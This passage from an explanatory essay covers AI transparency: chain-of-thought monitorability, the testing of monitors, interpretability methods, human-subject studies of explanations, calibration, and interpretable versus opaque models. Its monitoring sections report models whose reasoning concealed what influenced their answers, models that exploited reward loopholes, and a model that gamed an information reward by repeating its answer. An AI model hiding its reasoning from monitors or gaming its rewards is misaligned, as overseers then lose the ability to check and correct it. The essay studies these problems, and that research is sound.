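If the reasoning carries 0.02 units of information about Y, reading it can improve the monitor's accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. If it carries none, reading it cannot improve accuracy at all. Reasoning can carry information about the output without carrying any about Y. For example, it could determine the tone and length of the letter without indicating whether the income will be right.

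The measure can also understate how useful reasoning is to a reader. If all 16 runs derive the same answer with equally good reasoning, each scores zero, because no run's reasoning makes its answer more likely than the other runs' reasoning does. An ideal observer could have predicted the answer from the prompt, but a loan officer might need the derivation. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a fact may be easier to find in the reasoning than to work out without it, and that their analysis leaves out this benefit. The calculation also requires the model's own probabilities, so an outsider can't do it for a model available only through a chat window.

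### Testing the monitor

A more direct approach is to give a monitor the reasoning and check what the monitor gets right. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, does this with a large suite of three kinds of tests.

| Test | What the testers do | What the monitor has to say |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the task, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
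| Process | Set a problem that has only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Set a task where a grader can check the result for some property | Whether the result has it, for example whether a program cheats its tests |

The score, g-mean², is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating programs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72. One that flags every program catches all the cheating ones but scores 0, because it clears none of the honest ones. Accuracy doesn't have this safeguard, as the example of the loan model that lent to everybody shows. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other developers can run much of the suite.

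When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap was narrower for longer pieces of reasoning.

On two of the tests, Astra scored lower even when it wrote at length. One of these tests adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's reasoning revealed less about the opinion's influence than Sol's did, although its final answers cited the opinion more often.

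Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers generally did better than they had with Sol. OpenAI reviewed the individual cases and found that some of this improvement wasn't real. On one test, Sol's lower score came from two missed cases. On another, Astra was worse at concealing a forbidden task that the testers had assigned it. A higher monitorability score can therefore reflect a more open model, a less skilled one, or the monitor's trouble with the comparison model.

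### Work that never reaches the page

All of these measures depend on the model having to write its reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much models can do without writing their reasoning down by giving them mathematics problems to answer with no written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models AISI had tested managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

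This affects the coverage scores as well. Emmons and colleagues chose tasks that were hard enough in 2025 to force models to reason in writing. Astra may not need written reasoning for some of those tasks, in which case it could write a complete derivation after reaching its answer and still get a full score. Anyone who uses the measure on newer models will first need to check that the models fail the tasks when they can't write out their reasoning.

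OpenAI also measures controllability, or how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning when instructed. Its test pairs benchmark questions with instructions such as using only lowercase letters in the chain of thought. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't adjust its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* in March 2026. Six months later, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

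Controllability measures what a model can do when instructed, and a model might never use that ability unprompted. But the trend also appears outside one company's tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on AISI's pre-release testing of frontier models and find that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

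### What training does to readable reasoning

The usual precaution is not to grade the chain of thought during training. A developer that rewards reasoning for looking good may get reasoning that looks good whatever the model does. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) states that the company does not train on the chain of thought. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure of this kind affected Astra.

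Developers can also grade a model's reasoning during training by accident. OpenAI found that it had done this with some earlier models, investigated, and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the independent AI safety group Redwood Research, finds the evidence fairly convincing. Its author writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had.

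A model's reasoning may become harder to monitor even if it is never graded during training. Anwar and colleagues trained small models on three kinds of task, each with a loophole that let a bad answer earn full reward. On two of the three, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though nobody had graded the reasoning. The reasoning still looked honest and its intermediate steps were correct, but the final answer used the loophole. Rewarding the models for passing the monitor's checks made the monitor less accurate on all three.

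Some of the erosion comes from making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models do more without written reasoning when they have lower perplexity, which means they predict ordinary text better after the first stage of training. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. The researchers call these two measures imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence on perplexity and calls on every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. This would be easy to add to any transparency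 index, but it wouldn't reverse the trend, because developers are unlikely to give up predicting text well.

Training can also restore some of the monitorability it erodes. Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model for their information score as well as for satisfying the monitor. Coverage rose from 1.67 to 2.60 on programming and from 0.97 to 2.47 on translating theorems into the proof language Lean, while legibility stayed close to 4. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used a similar reward in a separate stage at the end of training. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three.

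A developer that trains on a measure can no longer rely on it as an independent check. Anwar and colleagues looked for this problem by training a larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, with the information reward and telling it in general terms what the evaluator rewarded. The share of its reasoning that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and its information score rose by about a quarter. They don't consider the increase meaningful, and coverage stayed fairly high at 3.52. But repeating the answer isn't the openness anyone wanted, and they could detect it only because they also counted repetitions.

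Many of the experts consulted for *Loss of Oversight*, a report that AISI published in May 2026, thought that training for oversight could become central to oversight as models come to depend less on written reasoning. The experts disagreed over whether the effects of this training would last outside training. They also disagreed over whether developers will move to "latent" reasoning, which would leave no text to score because the intermediate steps stay as numbers and never become words.

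### Looking inside

OpenAI is investigating alternatives that monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Interpretability researchers search these numbers for patterns that correspond to a concept, called features, and for groups of components that carry out a task together, called circuits.

A pattern inside a model that appears whenever a text mentions Texas may play no part in the model's answer. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues tested a common method for finding and labelling features on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The labels scored about as well as those for trained models. A sensible label, like a sensible heat map, is therefore weak evidence about what a model does.

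Researchers test a feature by predicting what will happen when they change it, then changing it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been incidental, the answer would have stayed the same.

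The same study provides a record of the model's internal computation, which hint tests lack. When the model added 36 and 59, one path inside it estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was legible and complete, and it led to the right answer, but it didn't describe the computation the model had used.

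To test a circuit, researchers remove the rest of the model. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with average values, this circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

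In the reverse test, the researchers disabled the heads that supplied the name. Other heads partly took over, so performance fell less than the disabled heads' normal role would suggest. Someone who tried only removal would have underestimated that role, much as sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the reasons in the nurse's letter differently.

These methods are still limited. Lindsey and colleagues say theirs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *MIB* (2025), Aaron Mueller and colleagues compared ways of locating circuits and concepts on four short tasks, including simple arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Some methods did clearly better than others, which suggests the field can measure its progress. But features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into concepts, were no better at locating a concept than the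 model's raw activations. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Prompting the model to do so worked better than any of the methods that altered its activations.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is closer to what an inspector would need. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as excessive deference to users, and gave an AI agent various tools for finding them. Tools for examining the models' internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that relied only on questioning the models. Several tools that worked well when tested alone didn't help the agent when it had to decide what to look for.

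## Do explanations help people understand and judge a system?

Suppose the nurse's bank now shows a loan officer a faithful explanation beside every score. The explanation can still fail to help her, because it may be too long to read in the time she has, or may describe how the model reached the score without helping her tell whether the score is right. It may also be so reassuring that she stops checking. Faithfulness is only about how accurately an explanation describes the model, so someone has to test explanations with the people who read them to find out whether the explanations help.

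### Four tests of understanding

Researchers test readers in four main ways.

| What they test | What it would mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Simulatability | The officer can predict what score the model will give a new applicant |
| Error detection | She notices that a score is based on a misread payslip |
| Appropriate reliance | She follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong |
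| Satisfaction | She rates the explanation as clear, helpful or convincing |

Simulatability is the easiest of these to define exactly. In the version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out, a person or a second model sees a question and the model's answer to it, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. The predictor does this first without the explanation and then with it:

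Gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes reliance, which is a choice, from trust, which is an attitude. An officer can say she distrusts a model and still approve everything it recommends.

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, since it takes only a questionnaire. But it often doesn't rise and fall with the other three, so it isn't a reliable substitute for them.

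### A visible model whose mistake went unnoticed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence. In its four experiments, 3,800 people used a simple model to help them estimate what New York apartments had sold for. The model added up an amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some people saw a version with two features and others a version with eight. Half of each group could see the arithmetic, and the other half saw only the resulting price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

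The people who saw the arithmetic were looking at the model itself, so the explanation was as faithful as possible. Those who saw the two-feature version predicted the model's output better than everyone else. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow its estimates any more closely, although doing so would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

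The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. People who could see the model's arithmetic stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the arithmetic made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price. The participants were also members of the public, and estate agents might have been better at spotting the mistake. Still, the experiments show that people can understand how a model works and be worse at noticing its errors.

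### Predicting what a language model will do

A language model's explanations of its answers can make people more confident in predicting its behavior without clearly making their predictions more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw a yes-or-no question and the answer a "robot" (GPT-4) had given, and guessed its answer to a related question. They guessed again after reading the robot's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance.

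Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people anticipate the model, but their evidence is much stronger for the language models they tested as guessers. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a strong language model and 30 for a weak one. However, language models are a poor substitute for human readers, because they made the same guess as the human participants only about 60% of the time, when coin flips would agree 50% of the time.

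The participants' comments suggest that people guessed well when an explanation stated a rule that the model also applied to the next question, and badly when it offered a vivid detail irrelevant to the next answer. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

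Results are worse for the behaviour that most needs explaining. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had models explain their own mistakes and other unusual behaviour, then tested whether the explanations helped five other models predict what the first models would do in altered situations. They did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often false.

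### Convincing whether right or wrong

Most people want to know whether to believe a model's answer, not how to predict it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from an invented language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

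| What came with Theta's answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether or not it was right. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation raised the average rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7. When Theta was right, the average rating with an explanation was 5.52. A company that surveyed its users would therefore have found that they rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of right ones.

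Whether explanations improve decisions overall depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people who saw explanations would be right 72% of the time and people who saw only sources 69%. If the model was right half the time, the figures would be 48% with explanations and 53% with only sources. So an explanation that only persuades people to agree with the model can raise average accuracy when the model is good, while making them more likely to accept its errors.

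People are so easily satisfied with explanations partly because they judge them by length and fluency. Kim and colleagues point out that developers tune language models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

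People can say an explanation helps them understand a system's reasoning even when it has no connection to that reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics that were too hard for most of them, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. One group saw R1's own written reasoning. Another saw an argument that a different model wrote afterwards to support R1's answer. When asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, people said yes 56.5% of the time for R1's reasoning and 83% of the time for the other model's argument. The second group also accepted 58% of wrong answers, the highest share of any group, compared with 54% among people who saw no explanation. With 25 people in each group, that difference is too small to mean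 much, but the difference in ratings is harder to dismiss.

Persuasive explanations do the most harm when the reader has information that the model lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. In the second half of the experiment, they could see each candidate's rating for personality fit, which they were told the AI could not see. People who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.7% for those who also saw a lengthy version of its reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the first group and 15.0 in the second. Part of that difference may come from the second group's higher starting point, because the reasoning had slightly improved decisions in the first half. A loan officer who has just spoken to an applicant's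 employer also has information that the model lacks, and reading the model's reasoning may lead her to give that call too little weight.

### Where explanations do help

These results don't justify giving up on explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations had opposite effects on two kinds of task. The first was visual puzzles in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing its explanation raised their confidence but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%.

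The second task used logic questions from the American law-school entrance test, and the AI answered 60% of them correctly. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while people who also read its explanation got 72.5%, more than the AI. Those who read the explanation agreed with more of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't. Explanations written by human experts helped much less.

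Each group on the logic test had only 20 people, but the effect is large. The results probably differ because a reader can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is nearly as hard to check as the puzzle is to solve. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could check a claim about South America's population only if they had a source. If this is right, an explanation helps people judge an answer when checking the explanation is easier than finding the answer themselves. The loan officer would then be helped more by "Income: €1,400 a month", which can be compared with a payslip, than by a paragraph on the applicant's financial resilience.

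### Stated uncertainty

A system can also help people by reporting how likely it is to be wrong. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls this epistemic transparency. It fits the definition of transparency used so far, because a system's reliability on the case at hand is true information about it that an audience can use. People can use this information without understanding how the system works.

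Stated uncertainty is only useful if it is accurate. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 65 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. To get one figure for a whole test, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

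Expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 58 are right, its error is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.085.

The Brier score avoids the grouping. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first 100 answers, with 80% stated confidence and 65 right, score (65 × 0.2² + 35 × 0.8²) ÷ 100 = 0.25. If the stated confidence had been 65% each time, the score would have been about 0.23. Honest reporting always gives the best expected score, but greater knowledge also improves the score, so a good Brier score doesn't reflect calibration alone.

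As well as calibration, the loan officer needs the model's wrong answers to have lower confidence than its right ones. A model that gave every answer 65% confidence and got 65 out of 100 right would be perfectly calibrated, but she would have no idea which 35 answers to distrust. Researchers measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

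### How well do models know what they know?

On short questions, the best models judge their own confidence about as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though a single volunteer is weak evidence about people in general. Guessing at random and reporting a confidence that matched the odds would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

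Models can be far more overconfident about work at the edge of their abilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They discarded those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate of its chances was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%).

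Its estimates were still informative. It solved three of the eight problems it gave itself an 80% to 89% chance of solving, and only two of the 42 it gave itself a 50% to 59% chance of solving. A randomly chosen problem that it solved had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one that it failed to solve about 71% of the time. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problem to try first, but they weren't reliable enough for planning a year's work.

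Some of this overconfidence comes from how models report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' activations contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to this information. A stated "95%" can therefore be unfaithful, much as a written reason can. When the researchers adjusted the models so that their stated confidence followed the internal signal, calibration error fell substantially.

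### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

Explanations that reflect a model's confidence improve people's sense of when to doubt it, but often not their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right from its explanations alone. People gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, whereas the model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer at least 75% of the time. The researchers then looked at cases where the wording matched that internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. People's judgments of the model became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not.

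The participants had learned when to doubt the model but could not give better answers themselves. When they rejected its answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores led people to accept more high-confidence recommendations but did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In Cohen and colleagues' logic test, people who saw the AI's probabilities for each option scored 47.0%, no better than people who saw only its answer.

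Telling users that a system is uncertain is more useful when they can act on it. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), earlier studies found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people more likely to check an answer themselves and less likely to accept wrong ones. A loan officer who sees "60% confident" can check the applicant's payslip or ask a colleague, but if her bank gives her no time for either, the figure may only make her uneasy.

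### What better design can do

Designers can reduce several of these problems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw the model's arithmetic had missed the odd apartment because they had too much to read. When they added a note pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of rooms, seeing the arithmetic was essentially no longer a disadvantage. A bank could similarly mark applications unlike those in the model's training data.

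People who saw the arithmetic also corrected the model's mistakes better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. This doesn't always work, since the hiring managers in Chen and colleagues' study also made their own decision first, and the AI's reasoning still swayed them.

Another option is to present the case against an answer as well as the case for it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group. They accepted 67.7% of the right answers, compared with 60.4% among people who saw no explanation. A summary of the model's reasoning also improved both figures, by smaller margins, although Palod and colleagues call the two-sided format the only one that did. The groups were small, so the idea needs a larger trial before anyone builds a lending system around it.

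Pointing out contradictions may also help. Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, a share of about half. People got 30.3% of the questions right when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. Software that flagged contradictions would help more readers notice them, but it would not help with wrong explanations that are consistent.

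Sources help only if people open them, and 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never did. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer, and that designs which make people think before accepting advice may reduce over-reliance but take more effort. Most remedies require extra effort. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources increased the average time per question from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. An employee who confirms 300 refusals in an afternoon would need another two and a half hours if each took half a minute longer.

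### How much understanding is the nurse owed?

The people in these experiments were using a system's advice, whereas the nurse is affected by a decision that someone else made. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that transparency is meaningful to people in her position only if it connects to their lives and lets them act. By that standard, she needs to know that a loan of a typical size would have been approved, and whom to call if the file has her income wrong. She doesn't need to predict the model's scores for other applicants. But this information is far too little if she suspects that the bank treats nurses unfairly.

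Suppose the bank tests refused applicants and finds that half can identify what they would need to change after reading its letter, while nine in ten can after a 20-minute phone call. With 10,000 refusals a year, the calls would take more than 3,300 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees, and borrowers would probably pay for them through higher interest. Each applicant would also spend 20 minutes on the phone, and some would rather have a competent person recheck their file than learn how the score works.

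A better letter might raise the share who understand from five in ten to seven, which would make the choice easier but wouldn't remove it. The bank's manager and a consumer advocate could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the calls are worth the money and whom to call. The applicants who don't understand the letter may be those with little schooling or a different first language, so bringing everyone to the same understanding would cost more than giving everyone the same explanation. The Court of Justice requires explanations to be concise and easy to understand, but its ruling doesn't set the share of readers who must understand them.

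## Does transparency cost accuracy?

The nurse's bank could avoid many of these problems by using an old-fashioned scorecard, which a loan officer can follow line by line. The usual objection is that the bank would then make more mistakes. The bank can check this by testing both models on the same past borrowers. But if the scorecard does make more mistakes, no test can settle how many extra ones are worth accepting for a model that people can follow.

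### Three rules against 130 factors

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the idea that accuracy requires a black box, which she calls a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. She writes that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data when it is properly prepared. At the time, she had not come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box.

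Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while an algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make typing errors. If they enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, a form with 130 factors has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error.

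COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. So the comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy by buying a secret model, but it doesn't show whether complex models can be more accurate. Rudin's evidence on that question comes from other studies, in which interpretable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

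CORELS finds its rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy the user would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose the bank has a five-rule model that is wrong about 11% of past borrowers and a twelve-rule model that is wrong about 9%. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.16 and 0.21, so the algorithm picks the short model. If λ is 0.001, they are 0.115 and 0.102, and it picks the long one. An engineer who sets λ has therefore already decided how much accuracy simplicity is worth, perhaps without telling anyone.

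### Why there may be a simple model to find

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. One lending model might rely on missed payments and income and another on savings and years in the same job, and both might be right about 88% of borrowers. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, study the set of all such models, the Rashomon set, which can be written as

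all models f for which error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is the margin within which models count as equally good.

"A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise" finds that when data are noisier, a larger share of the models considered are nearly as accurate as the best one. Loan data are noisy, for example, because borrowers can default after illness, divorce or job loss, which aren't in the file when they apply, so two people with identical files can turn out differently. A complicated model fitted to such data picks up chance patterns that don't recur, and does worse on new cases. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler kinds of model, a larger share of which come close to the best.

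*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why some of the good models should be simple. If there are very many good models, they fill whole regions of the space of possible models. Simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, so a large enough region will contain a simple model.

Credit scoring provided an early example. When Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complexity, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac replied that he had found otherwise. His models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

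By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely but not guaranteed. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that it is easy to construct datasets with very few good models. Someone also has to choose ε. If the bank treats models within two percentage points of the best as equally good, it will probably find a simple one among them, but a two-point drop in accuracy means 200 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data as a quick check. If they all perform about equally well, a simple model may well match them.

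### What recent comparisons show

A newer kind of interpretable model, the generalised additive model, draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(loan size) + f₃(missed payments) + …

A generalized additive model makes predictions by adding up a separate curve for each input, so a loan officer can see, for example, how the risk changes with income. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these models with seven commonly used ones on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

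A plain sum can fail in a case like the nurse's. Her loan size and income raised her refusal score far more in combination than separately, and adding two separate curves can't reproduce that. The bank could fix this by adding a column for the ratio of loan size to income. Rudin has this sort of preparation in mind, and it takes someone who knows about lending.

Opaque models have also improved. Developers train a "tabular foundation model" once, usually on a huge number of artificial tables. It can then take a new table of past cases and make predictions without further training. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) tested one of these, TabICLv2, against many other models on four collections of datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of four of the models.

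| Model | Interpretable? | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | No | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (many decision trees combined) | No | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine (an additive model) | Yes | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | Yes | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

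Across all 386 tests, the explainable boosting machine was about one percentage point less accurate than CatBoost, an opaque model of the kind that long dominated this field. That fits Rudin's argument well. But the explainable boosting machine was about 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2, a large pretrained network. Rudin wrote in 2025 that the huge neural networks behind image and language systems "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. Large pretrained networks have now improved accuracy on tables in general.

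The gap could be smaller for a bank. The averages mix noisy datasets with clean ones, and Rudin would expect complex models to do better on the clean ones. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited the training data to 1,600 rows, which probably helps a model that has already learned from other tables. Most banks have far more past borrowers than that.

Rankings can make the accuracy gap look larger than it is. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax* that their own tabular foundation model has a rating of 1,676 on the TabArena benchmark, compared with 1,000 for a standard random forest (a combination of decision trees). The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a difference of 676 means that the new model should beat the random forest about 98% of the time. But an Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that won every comparison by a tenth of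 a percentage point would rank as high as one that won every comparison by ten points.

Some researchers try to preserve an opaque model's accuracy while making only its last step interpretable. Eisenberg and colleagues use TabICLv2 to find past cases similar to a new one, then predict with a simple weighted sum fitted partly to those cases. This method was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a method that predicts with a weighted average of past outcomes, and reports accuracy within 0.2% of the original opaque model on 55 datasets. When Eisenberg and colleagues tested two versions of it, the better one was 0.5 to 4.6 points less accurate than the newer TabICLv2, depending on the collection of datasets. With either method, the bank could tell the nurse which past borrowers affected her result,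 but not why the model treated them as similar to her. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how much of the model people want to be able to follow.

Interpretable models also take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. The methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories, so a bank would have to try several.

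Understanding a model can help people improve its accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team and the power engineers could understand the models, they found mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Benchmarks can't show this benefit because their datasets are fixed.

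### Images, language and general-purpose models

Rudin's argument is much weaker for photographs and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels wouldn't be useful. These tasks also have little noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate both fields.

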